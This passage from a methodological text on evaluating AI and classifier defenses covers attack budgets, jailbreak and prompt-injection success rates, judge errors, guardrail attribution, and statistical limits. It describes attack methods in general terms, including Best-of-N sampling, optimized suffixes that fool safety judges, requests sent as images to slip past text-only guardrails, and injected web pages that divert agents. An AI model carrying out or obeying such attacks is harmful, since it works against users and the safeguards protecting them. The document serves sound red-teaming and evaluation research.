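Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD, whose automatic step size prevents some of these faults but not all of them. The distilled network had 99% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. The defense in "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" had 3% accuracy with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. In both cases an indicator triggered on the attack that failed, which would have warned a tester who had run only that attack.

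Pintor and colleagues' most contested finding concerns six robust classifiers, most of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. For five of these classifiers, unconstrained attacks failed on two to five of the ten images tested, and for the sixth they failed on all ten. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong. An attack that gets stuck with unlimited changes might also get stuck within 8/255, but that doesn't mean there are more adversarial examples to find within that limit. The indicator gives a reason to try another loss, but the comparison includes no repaired attack on these six classifiers, so it can't show whether their robust accuracy is lower than reported.

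A program can compute all six indicators, but a person still has to apply some of the remedies, such as designing an attack on the whole defense or finding a better loss. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program has none.

### AttackBench

Two programs that claim to run the same attack may differ greatly in strength. AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, measures these differences by running 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attack gets the same budget of forward and backward passes through the network, so none benefits from hidden restarts. The benchmark also keeps the best image found at any point in the search, so a success still counts if the attack fails to return it.

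For each network, AttackBench plots accuracy under each attack against the size of the permitted change. It then draws a combined curve showing the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each size. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its own curve and the combined one, and is 100% when the two coincide. Its overall score is the average across the networks.

Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. An evaluation that names only "Auto-PGD" therefore omits details that could greatly change its result. Other programs crashed under certain conditions. Auto-PGD was one of the few attacks that did consistently well, though it needed more computation than some others.

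A high score is a good reason to start with that program. But the scores only measure attacks relative to each other, so they would not reveal a weakness that all 102 share. They also don't predict how an attack will do against a new defense that interferes with it.

### Success against the number of attempts

For a language model, the attack budget is often the number of attempts. Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, to see whether the curve is still rising, is the equivalent of doubling the steps.

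Anthropic published figures of this kind with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, using a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Willison (2025) transcribed them from Anthropic's chart for *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. The last column shows the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed if each had the same independent chance of success as the first.

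| Model, with reasoning on | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 10 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 74% |

If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. For Opus 4.5, that gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured figures are lower because some cases are harder than others. If case $i$ has its own probability $p_i$, the share of $N$ cases broken after $k$ attempts is

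$$S(k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Attacks succeed early on the easy cases, so most later attempts are on the hard ones. A simple mixture model reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures. If attacks never succeed on 37% of cases and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of success, the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 4.7%, 34% and 63%.

A claim of safety should not extend past the largest number of attempts tested. Suppose each attempt on the 37% of cases that the attack didn't break has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. The overall success rate would be 63.4% after a hundred attempts, too close to 63.0% to notice the difference, but about 86% after 10,000. A curve measured up to a hundred attempts therefore can't show whether those cases are safe or just rarely broken.

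The number of attempts allowed also affects comparisons between models. Gemini 3 Pro looks 2.7 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 at one attempt and about 1.5 times as vulnerable at a hundred.

These attacks were strong but not adaptive. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, expert attackers wrote them in a public competition, and Gray Swan selected those that worked on several models. An attacker who studied Opus 4.5 could send the same prompts and others besides, so 63.0% is better read as a minimum for such an attacker on these cases. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the three figures (4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%) to Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, in coding environments. But the system card reports that Shade succeeded in that test 10.0% of the time after 200 attempts with extended reasoning and 17.5% without it. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*,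 in The Decoder, attributes the three figures to Gray Swan's benchmark, like the system card.

In tests where the model operated a computer, the attack tool Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, even after 200 attempts and without extra safeguards. Its 85.7% success rate against Sonnet 4.5 is a good positive control. Anthropic still concluded that it needed stronger attacks, because an attack that never succeeds can't measure further progress.

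After 200 attempts, Shade succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 more often with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%). All the 200-attempt rates in that test are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that it used 14 scenarios. The two rates therefore probably differ by a single scenario, which could easily be chance.

Figures from 2026 are much lower, but they come from a different test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that 2.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. TechFeed reports single-attempt rates of 0.2% and 0.5%. It says this benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, replaced the older one because Claude models had nearly saturated it. The drop from 63.0% to 2.0% therefore reflects a different model, different attacks and a limit of 15 attempts instead of 100.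 The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is sounder, though it too uses a fixed collection of attacks.

A success rate "with 100 attempts" can also mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of environments where at least one succeeds. In Anthropic's test of its browser extension, an adaptive attacker gets 100 attempts in each environment, and the reported rate, 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards, is the share of attempts that succeed. If there were 20 environments, that would be 28 successes in 2,000 attempts. The attacker would have broken 5% of environments if all 28 successes were in one, and 100% if they were spread over all 20. VentureBeat calls the share of environments with at least one success the harder measure, and that measure corresponds to the 63.0%.

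### Adaptation or repetition

More attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed and feedback to learn from. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, tests attackers that get both. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees all the earlier responses and can change its approach, while the defender treats each message as new.

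Attacks succeeded 0 to 1% of the time with only the attacker's first message and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time with all 15 rounds, so a one-message test would have made every defender look almost perfect.

Repetition, rather than adaptation, could explain much of the increase. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, and with a 0.5% chance about 7%. To separate the two effects, a tester could compare 15 adaptive rounds with 15 fresh first messages that don't use any feedback. If the success rates are similar, the feedback isn't helping the attacker much, and a better attacker might succeed considerably more often.

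Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successes as the best one alone. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. An attacker that fails overall may therefore have missed a scenario where the defender is weak.

### How large the budget should be

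Researchers who break defenses generally want tests to put no practical limit on the attacker's effort. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will take as long as necessary to find the best attack. They point out that few realistic threat models would let an attacker take 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Narisetty and colleagues write that a defense whose failure rate keeps climbing with repeated attempts "reduces incidents; it does not bound them". Willison concludes from the Opus 4.5 figures that developers should assume a motivated attacker will get through and design their applications accordingly.

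Developers reply that making attacks harder is worthwhile even if it doesn't stop them all. Anthropic presents its Opus 4.5 results to show "meaningful progress, not to claim the problem is solved", and says determined attackers with enough time will probably do better than its figures suggest. The human competition run by Nasr and colleagues partly supports this argument. MELON failed in the end, but it made successful submissions much rarer, and some attackers would give up long before making hundreds of attempts.

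Much of the disagreement depends on whether anything limits the attacker. Nobody can stop a person who has a classifier's weights from running PGD for another hour. But a company that hosts a language model can count a user's attempts and suspend the account, so a limit on attempts may be realistic. That limit is then part of the defense, and the tester should check whether an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts.

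Limits are harder to justify for prompt injection. Anthropic notes that one malicious web page can reach every agent that visits it. If 1,000 agents read the page and each has a 4.7% chance of obeying it, about 47 will obey, even though the attacker wrote only one injection and attacked each agent only once.

Even where a limit on attempts is realistic, it applies only to the live system. An attacker can spend months developing prompts on similar models and then use a single attempt on the real one. In Gray Swan's older benchmark, prompts developed on some models often worked on others. A claim limited to ten attempts is therefore reasonable if the tester had ample time and computing power to prepare those ten. The claim is more useful if the tester continues past the tenth attempt and publishes the full curve of attack success against number of attempts, so readers who expect a more persistent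 attacker can see how quickly the protection weakens.

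## Scoring attacks and crediting the defense

Plotting a curve of success against attempts requires deciding whether each attempt worked. For an image classifier, a program can do this by comparing the correct label with the classifier's output. If a photograph of a dog is changed within the allowed limit and the classifier outputs "truck", the attack succeeded.

People may disagree about whether a language model's free-text answer is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that human graders who aren't experts struggle to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. An attacker can also get a model to produce harmful text by asking it to repeat that text, which reveals no meaningful new weakness. The tester therefore has to decide in advance whether to count partial or incorrect answers as successful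 attacks.

Agents are easier to score, because a program can check whether the agent sent the private file. Papers still need to state what counts as a successful attack. In the human competition run by Nasr and colleagues, an injection earned points only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's, but their published success rates count any injection that completed the attacker's task.

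### Exact checks, people and model judges

Exact checks take little compute and are repeatable, and persuasive text can't change their results. But they can still test for the wrong thing, like the leak scorer that would have missed an encoded secret. Nasr and colleagues found cases where the benchmark's automatic check was wrong and had people rule on appeals.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of defenses for AI agents, used models to judge whether attacks succeeded and had people check the verdicts against the record of what the agent did. An attack counted only if it had the intended effect, so an agent that only read malicious text did not count as compromised. The reviewers checked equal numbers of judged successes and failures from two judges. They agreed with 94% of one judge's verdicts and 98% of the other's, and every error was a failed attack that had been judged a success.

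Human graders also need a rule for what counts as a successful attack. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of model judges, people rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and any rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. They rated the model's willingness to help, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as a success. Counting only usable instructions would give a lower success rate for the same responses.

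Most jailbreak studies use a model as the judge, because having people grade thousands of responses is too slow and expensive. The judge may be a classifier trained for the job or a general model with a written rubric. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labeled responses. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, reached 89.5% agreement. Judges that gave a single overall verdict generally did worse.

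Accuracy alone can make a judge look better than it is. Mu's second set had 330 responses, none of them refusals, and only 73 were real successes. JailbreakBench's judge classified 85.5% of these responses correctly, but only 64.7% of the responses it labeled successes were real ones.

That last figure is the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. The judge's recall is the share of real successes that it reports. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both for four judges on 596 responses, about 45% of which people had labeled harmful. The last column, derived from Gao's figures, gives the attack success rate each judge would have reported.

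| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a rubric | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with a rubric | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with a rubric | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore support a claim of 3% or 53%. The three general models are small, and Gao did not tune their rubric, so a larger model with a better rubric should miss less. The responses also came from the set built to validate the HarmBench classifier, which may favor that classifier. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) likewise found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the model and the wording of its prompt.

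*A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges much less accurate than Mu did, with results close to chance. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain harmful requests. The difference is partly because people labeled only responses that another judge had already called harmful, and the comparison used equal numbers of real and false successes. That removed the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. The near-chance figure is therefore a fair warning about responses that an attack search selects because a judge rated them harmful, but it doesn't apply to a judge's verdicts in general.

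### Attacks that fool the judge

An attack that uses a judge's score to improve itself may learn to fool the judge instead of the defended model. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, success meant getting the model to output a chosen phrase. Their attacker found that repeating a string many times made the model more likely to echo it, which earned a high score but showed little about the defense. They checked all their attacks by hand to make sure no reported success came from a scoring flaw.

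An attacker who keeps trying can fool a judge even without feedback. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, it has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one in 1,000 independent tries, even if the model never complies. Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, benefits from this. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once each rate was multiplied by the judge's precision. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they were almost unanimous and still wrong. Collecting several flagged responses per request was more reliable than stopping at the first.

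Precision also falls as a defense improves. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a scorer that reported many jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. If a share $\pi$ of attempts really succeed, and the scorer flags a share $\eta$ of real successes and a share $\phi$ of failures, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta+(1-\pi)\phi}$$

*Agentic Security* estimates that common scorers that look for telltale words flag about 90% of successful attempts ($\eta \approx 0.9$) and about 30% of failed ones ($\phi \approx 0.3$). If half of the attempts succeed, 75% of the flagged attempts are real successes. If a defense cuts the success rate to 2%, only about 6% of the flagged attempts are. Precision measured on the undefended model therefore can't be reused for the defended one.

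Judges can also err in the defense's favor. Gao added a one-sentence refusal to the start of harmful responses that each judge had correctly flagged, leaving the rest unchanged. The three general models reversed between 39% and 88% of their verdicts. The HarmBench classifier almost never did, but a GCG suffix optimized against its weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people reviewed 80 of the reversed cases, and all 80 were still harmful. In two of them, the opening refusal had also misled one of the reviewers.

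The worst case is a defense that uses the judge as its own output filter. Rando and colleagues point out that it would block every output the judge labels unsafe and so get a perfect score by definition.

### Correcting the success rate by hand

Suppose a tester runs 500 attacks and the judge scores 100 of them as successes, for a reported rate of 20%. The tester reads a random 50 of those 100 and finds that 10 are false. The corrected estimate is 80 real successes, or 16% of the 500 attacks. With a sample of 50, the true number could plausibly be from about 70 to 87.

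This estimate leaves out any successes among the 400 attacks that the judge scored as failures. Suppose the tester also reads 50 of those, drawn at random, and finds two real successes. That is 4%, which suggests about 16 missed successes in the 400:

$$100\times(1-0.20)+400\times 0.04=96$$

The estimate is now 19.2%, close to its starting value. The second term is rough because it is based on two cases in 50, so a tester with time to read more cases should choose them from the judged failures.

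Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which corrects only for false successes. This works well for the HarmBench classifier, whose rate falls from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. Qwen2.5 7B's rate stays at 8% because nearly all of its errors are successful attacks it missed. Gao makes the same point about the general models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't be used to estimate misses either, because its graders saw only responses that a judge had flagged.

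The sample used to check the judge should come from the defended model and cover each attack separately, because a judge that is accurate on one attack's responses may be poor on another's. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses that screen the input, had three people check a subset of its judge's labels and settled disagreements by majority vote.

### Noise in the rest of the evaluation

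The judge is only one source of error. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines three stages of a jailbreak evaluation: the dataset of harmful requests, the attack algorithm, and the generation and judging of responses. Its examples show how far each stage can change a result.

| Stage | What varied | Effect on the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
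| Dataset | Chance, with 150 requests | 95% interval of 42% to 58% around a measured 50% |
| Algorithm | Handling of one invisible space, on Llama 2 | 63% or 91% |
| Algorithm | Small choices of setup, on Llama 3.1 | 71% to 85% |
| Evaluation | HarmBench or StrongReject as judge | Up to 25 points apart |

The missing space is easy to overlook because Llama 2 begins every response with a space token that disappears when the software turns tokens into text. Code that leaves it out makes GCG optimize for a sequence the model would almost never produce. The small choices in the third row include the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the weights. Leaving out the system message lowered the rate further, to 47%.

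For the last row, the two judges scored 5.27 million responses from 25 models under 10 attacks. StrongReject is stricter, so its attack success rates were lower throughout. The gap between the judges varied by as much as 24 points from model to model, which was enough to change the models' ranking.

Beyer and colleagues also rechecked a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests, reading the figures off a chart. With an automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of the requests and Claude 78.9%. If the models were equally robust, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. Human grading raised Claude's figure more than o1's, to 90% and 92% respectively, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 38% of the time.

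They recommend using larger datasets in full, documenting templates, tokenization and numerical precision completely, and comparing attacks at equal effort or equal success rates. For scoring, they suggest using several judges, having humans check about 100 responses for each new attack or defense, and sampling several responses per prompt, because a model whose most likely response is a refusal may still comply in another.

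They also argue for small datasets, which make research affordable and are good enough when an effect is large. An attack that works on 45 of 50 requests is enough to refute a claim of near-zero attack success, but 50 requests are far too few to show that one defense is five percentage points better than another.

### Which part of the system refused

Even a correct success rate describes the whole system, so a buyer can't tell from it what a particular guardrail contributed. A language model trained to refuse harmful requests will refuse many of them without a guardrail. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the guardrail's refusals from the model's. Their guardrails read each prompt and, if it looks unsafe, return a fixed refusal message without calling the model, so any response that matches the message exactly came from the guardrail. A judge then counts the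 model's own refusals among the remaining responses. A tester can do this with saved responses.

They applied this to WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests per test.

| What the guardrail read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
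| The encoded attack, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoded attack | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can reduce WildGuard's block rate to 0% by sending requests as images, which WildGuard never receives. It blocked all 100 requests sent as text and none when the same words were sent as images. The whole system can still look safe when the guardrail blocks nothing. With the requests in images, one model behind a text-only guardrail gave 91 refusals out of 100, none of which came from the guardrail. Behind a guardrail that reads images, the same model's setup gave 100 refusals, 99 of which came from the guardrail.

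The middle row shows the result a company would get against an encoded text attack, where the model accounts for more of the refusals than the guardrail. The 99% figure comes from a mistake by the evaluator. The attacker had disguised the request, for instance as a programming exercise, but the test software gave the guardrail the benchmark's original wording, which no guardrail in use would have. Measured attack success was 1% with this mistake and 25% to 48% when the guardrail received what the attacker had sent.

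A stronger attack would not reveal this error. The test software passes the guardrail the original request, however well the attacker disguised it, so the guardrail still blocks it. To find the error, the tester has to record the exact text each component received and compare it with what the attacker sent. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to test software and benchmarks that store the plain request beside the attack or can't represent the difference between them. They found this hazard in several public code bases but only one measured result that it had inflated, so such inflation may not be common.

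The guardrail's share of refusals also doesn't measure its benefit, because the guardrail gets credit even for blocking requests that the model would have refused anyway. On one of the two models, the guardrail produced 45% of the refusals to an attack disguised as code, but it reduced the attack's success rate only from 57% to 48%. To measure the benefit, a tester has to run the same attacks on the model alone.

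### What the defense costs

A defense that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so every attack result needs to be accompanied by a result on ordinary inputs from the same version of the defense with the same settings. In one set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, the setup with the best safety score on Google's Gemini models refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests.

For an image classifier, the drawback of a defense is lost accuracy on unaltered photographs. If the defense includes a detector, unaltered photographs that the detector rejects should count as errors. If the classifier labels 95% of these photographs correctly and the detector rejects 5% of them, regardless of whether the classifier is right, about 90% receive a correct answer. For an agent, the natural measure is the share of tasks it still completes. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5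 Pro completed as many tasks with Protect AI's filter as with PIGuard, but Protect AI's filter stopped fewer attacks.

The drawback of defending a chatbot is over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless requests. Testers often measure it with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. Beyer and colleagues warn that some sets of these questions include requests a developer might reasonably want refused, such as one for a realistic phishing email to learn from.

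The share of harmless requests that a defense blocks depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses. The differences that Zhang and colleagues report imply that WildGuard blocked about 78% of harmless requests chosen to be difficult and 13% of ordinary ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked about 10% and 1%, but it also caught only 81 of the 100 plain harmful requests, while WildGuard caught all of them. A tester should report results for both kinds of harmless request, since the difficult ones exaggerate how often the defense would block harmless requests in daily use, and the ordinary ones can hide a serious problem for someone like a nurse asking about overdoses.

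Defenses can also learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. Three gave fewer unsafe responses with the jailbreaks than without them. These models may have been refusing because of the prompts' style, but real robustness, judge errors or a failure to understand the altered prompts could also explain the result. Putting harmless requests into the same jailbreak formats would help separate these explanations.

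Many detectors score each input and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Developers can lower the threshold to miss fewer attacks, but this causes more false alarms. These invented figures are for a detector that screens email for prompt injections.

| Threshold | Injections caught | Ordinary emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 30% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

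Plotting the second column against the third for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is the chance that a random injection scores higher than a random ordinary email, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same curve can be used to test a judge. For one judge in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made the judge reliable.

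The area under the ROC curve can hide how poorly a detector performs in practice, because most of the thresholds it covers raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose 10 of 10,000 emails contain injections. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches 8 of them and flags about 200 ordinary emails. If people won't tolerate more than 10 false alarms, the threshold has to be about 0.9, and the detector misses 6 of the 10 injections.

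An adaptive attacker writes injections that the detector scores low, so it catches a smaller share of them at each threshold while flagging the same share of ordinary emails. The tester should therefore use injections written against this detector to plot the share caught against the false-alarm rate, and report the share caught at a false-alarm rate that the detector's users would accept.

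## Combining the results and wording the claim

The tester can combine the attacks' scores in several ways, some of which make the defense look much better than it is. In an example with invented numbers, the tester has 200 cases for the email assistant with a screening model in front of it, each with a different user task and a different harmful action for the injection to cause. Attack A searches for wording that gets past the screen and still diverts the assistant. Attack B has a language model rewrite injections after seeing the assistant's responses. In attack C, people who know how the screen works write the injections. A succeeds on 60 cases, B on 50 and C on 40.

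The average success rate across the three attacks is 25%, and the highest is 30%. Neither figure measures how often an attacker who can use all three would succeed, and few threat models give a reason why an attacker couldn't use all three.

### The per-example worst case

An attacker needs only one attack to work on a case, so the tester should count the case as lost if any of them does. Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the defended model still behaves correctly on case $x$ under attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ cases and a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, robust accuracy is

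$$R=\frac1N\sum_{x}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} c_a(x)$$

The minimum for a case is 0 if any attack succeeds on it. Taking the minimum on each case before averaging allows the strongest attack to differ from case to case.

For any one attack $b$, the minimum over all attacks is at most $c_b(x)$ on every case. Averaging over the cases preserves the inequality, and it holds whichever attack $b$ is, so

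$$R\;\le\;\min_{b\in\mathcal{A}}\;\frac1N\sum_{x} c_b(x)$$

Robust accuracy can't exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack. The two are equal only if one attack breaks every case that the others break.

Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-example score, though they say the worst single attack often gives nearly the same figure. In the AutoAttack results on four image defenses, the two scores never differed by more than two points. The per-example score also avoids the confusion that arises when one defense does better against attack X and another does better against attack Y, a comparison that is of little use if X is strong and Y is weak.

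The unaltered input belongs in the set of attacks, since an attacker can always send it. *RedCodeAgent* (2025), a study of automated attacks on coding agents, combines five methods this way, including the unaltered request. It also describes a faster version that stops at the first success, which gives the same total but doesn't show which of the remaining attacks would have worked.

### Overlap between attacks

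Suppose A and B both succeed on 20 cases, A and C on 10, B and C on 15, and all three on 5. The number of cases lost to at least one attack is

$$60+50+40-20-10-15+5=110$$

Adding the three totals counts some cases more than once, so the tester subtracts the overlaps. This subtraction completely removes the five cases common to all three attacks, so the last term adds them back. At least one attack succeeds on 110 of the 200 cases, or 55%, so the assistant's robust accuracy is 45%, compared with 70% under attack A alone.

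| Attack | Cases it broke | Cases no other attack broke | Total if the tester had left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 35 | 75 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 90 |

C has the lowest success rate, but leaving it out would hide as many lost cases as leaving out B.

The three success rates alone don't determine the combined total. If A broke every case that B and C broke, the total would be 60, and if no two attacks broke the same case, it would be 150, so robust accuracy could be anywhere from 25% to 70%. Assuming that the attacks succeed independently gives 116 cases, which is close to the actual total here but may not be in other tests.

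In 75 of the 110 lost cases, only one attack succeeded. This suggests that a fourth, different attack would break some of the remaining 90 cases. Those 75 are also the best cases for a person to check, because a single judge error is enough to put a case in that group.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured such overlaps on real models. They ran PAIR, the attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests, with each of its three standard sets of instructions. Across 100 harmful requests to Mistral 7B, the three versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 88%. They call this 88% figure union coverage.

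They also tested an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then sends the request in it. The best of its 36 settings succeeded on 81% of requests to Mistral 7B and 17% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. At least one of the 36 settings succeeded on 100% of requests to Mistral and 43% of requests to Llama.

Some of this gain may come from repetition. Three versions of PAIR get three chances at each request, and Maple and colleagues don't report how well the best version does when run three times. In the cipher attack, the best setting on Mistral 7B left every letter unchanged. Six versions of that setting, which differed only in the number of teaching examples, together reached 95%.

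*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repeated attempts can raise an attack's success rate. It re-examines a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model and GCG succeeded on 31%. The new method drew 392 responses to each request and submitted the most harmful-looking one to the judge, while GCG got a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

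They then sent plain harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, with the randomness of its responses increased. The model gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, the best had reached 88%, though with a different judge. Testers should therefore report the total number of attempts with a combined success rate, and make the same number of attempts on the undefended model.

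Maple and colleagues also anticipate an objection: the best single setting is the right one to report because it shows what an attacker can do. They reply that an attacker can try the other settings too. They would keep the best rate and add both union coverage and a measure of how far the best setting stands above the average one:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best}-\text{mean}}{\text{best}}$$

For the cipher attack on Mistral 7B, the best rate is 81% and the mean is 16%, which gives 0.80. This measure gives some indication of how much an attacker depends on finding the right setting, but a tester can raise it just by adding settings that never work. Adding those settings doesn't change union coverage, so union coverage is more useful for judging a defense.

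### Confidence limits

Suppose attack A had failed on all 200 cases. Its true success rate on similar cases could still be above zero, because the tester may have happened to pick 200 cases on which it doesn't work. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

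$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 200 cases the limit is 1.49%, and dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same answer. The tester can say with 95% confidence that this attack would succeed on fewer than about 1.5% of cases like these. Carter and Woolson, writing about early drug trials, warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no side effects.

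A limit of 1.5% can still be too high for a system with millions of users. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful output once in 1,000 requests. A test with 313 requests has a 73% chance of finding no harmful outputs. Cutting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 requests, and the largest of the eight test sets the paper reviews has 2,100.

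Each of these limits applies only to the attack tested. They come from treating the cases as a random sample of similar cases, but nobody picks attacks at random from all those that people might invent. For example, the fixed template that Nasr and colleagues tried on the undefended GPT-5 Mini failed in all 80 cases, which gives an upper limit of 3.7%, but their adaptive search succeeded on 75%.

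Many evaluations use a simpler formula for the interval, the measured rate $\hat p$ plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model tests in general. It fails for the results that defenders most like to report. With no successes, the square root is zero, so the interval has no width and suggests complete certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that such intervals were generally too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For independent cases, they recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

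$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

For 0 of 200, the interval runs from 0 to 1.9%. Its upper end is higher than 1.5% mainly because the interval is two-sided, so a report should state whether its limit is one-sided or two-sided.

The 110 lost cases give a Wilson interval of 48% to 62% for the loss rate, so the assistant's robust accuracy under these three attacks is probably between 38% and 52% on similar cases. The interval allows for luck in the choice of cases, but not for the chance that somebody finds a better attack, so the true robust accuracy could be as low as zero.

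### Repeated runs and related cases

A tester could also reach 200 failures by running attack A ten times on each of 20 cases, but reporting the same 1.5% limit would be a mistake. Suppose the attack always works on a tenth of all such cases and never on the others. A random sample of 20 cases would include none of the vulnerable ones about 12% of the time, and all 200 runs would then fail. With 20 independent cases, the upper limit on the share of cases that this attack breaks is 14%.

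Repeated runs are useful for measuring how often an attack breaks a particular case, but they can't replace more cases. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Answering each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

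Different cases can be related too. Agent benchmarks often combine a few user tasks with several injected goals, and if the agent handles one task carelessly, every injection in that task may succeed. Miller corrects the standard error for this by taking the cases in each group, or cluster, $c$ together:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}\approx\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^{2}}$$

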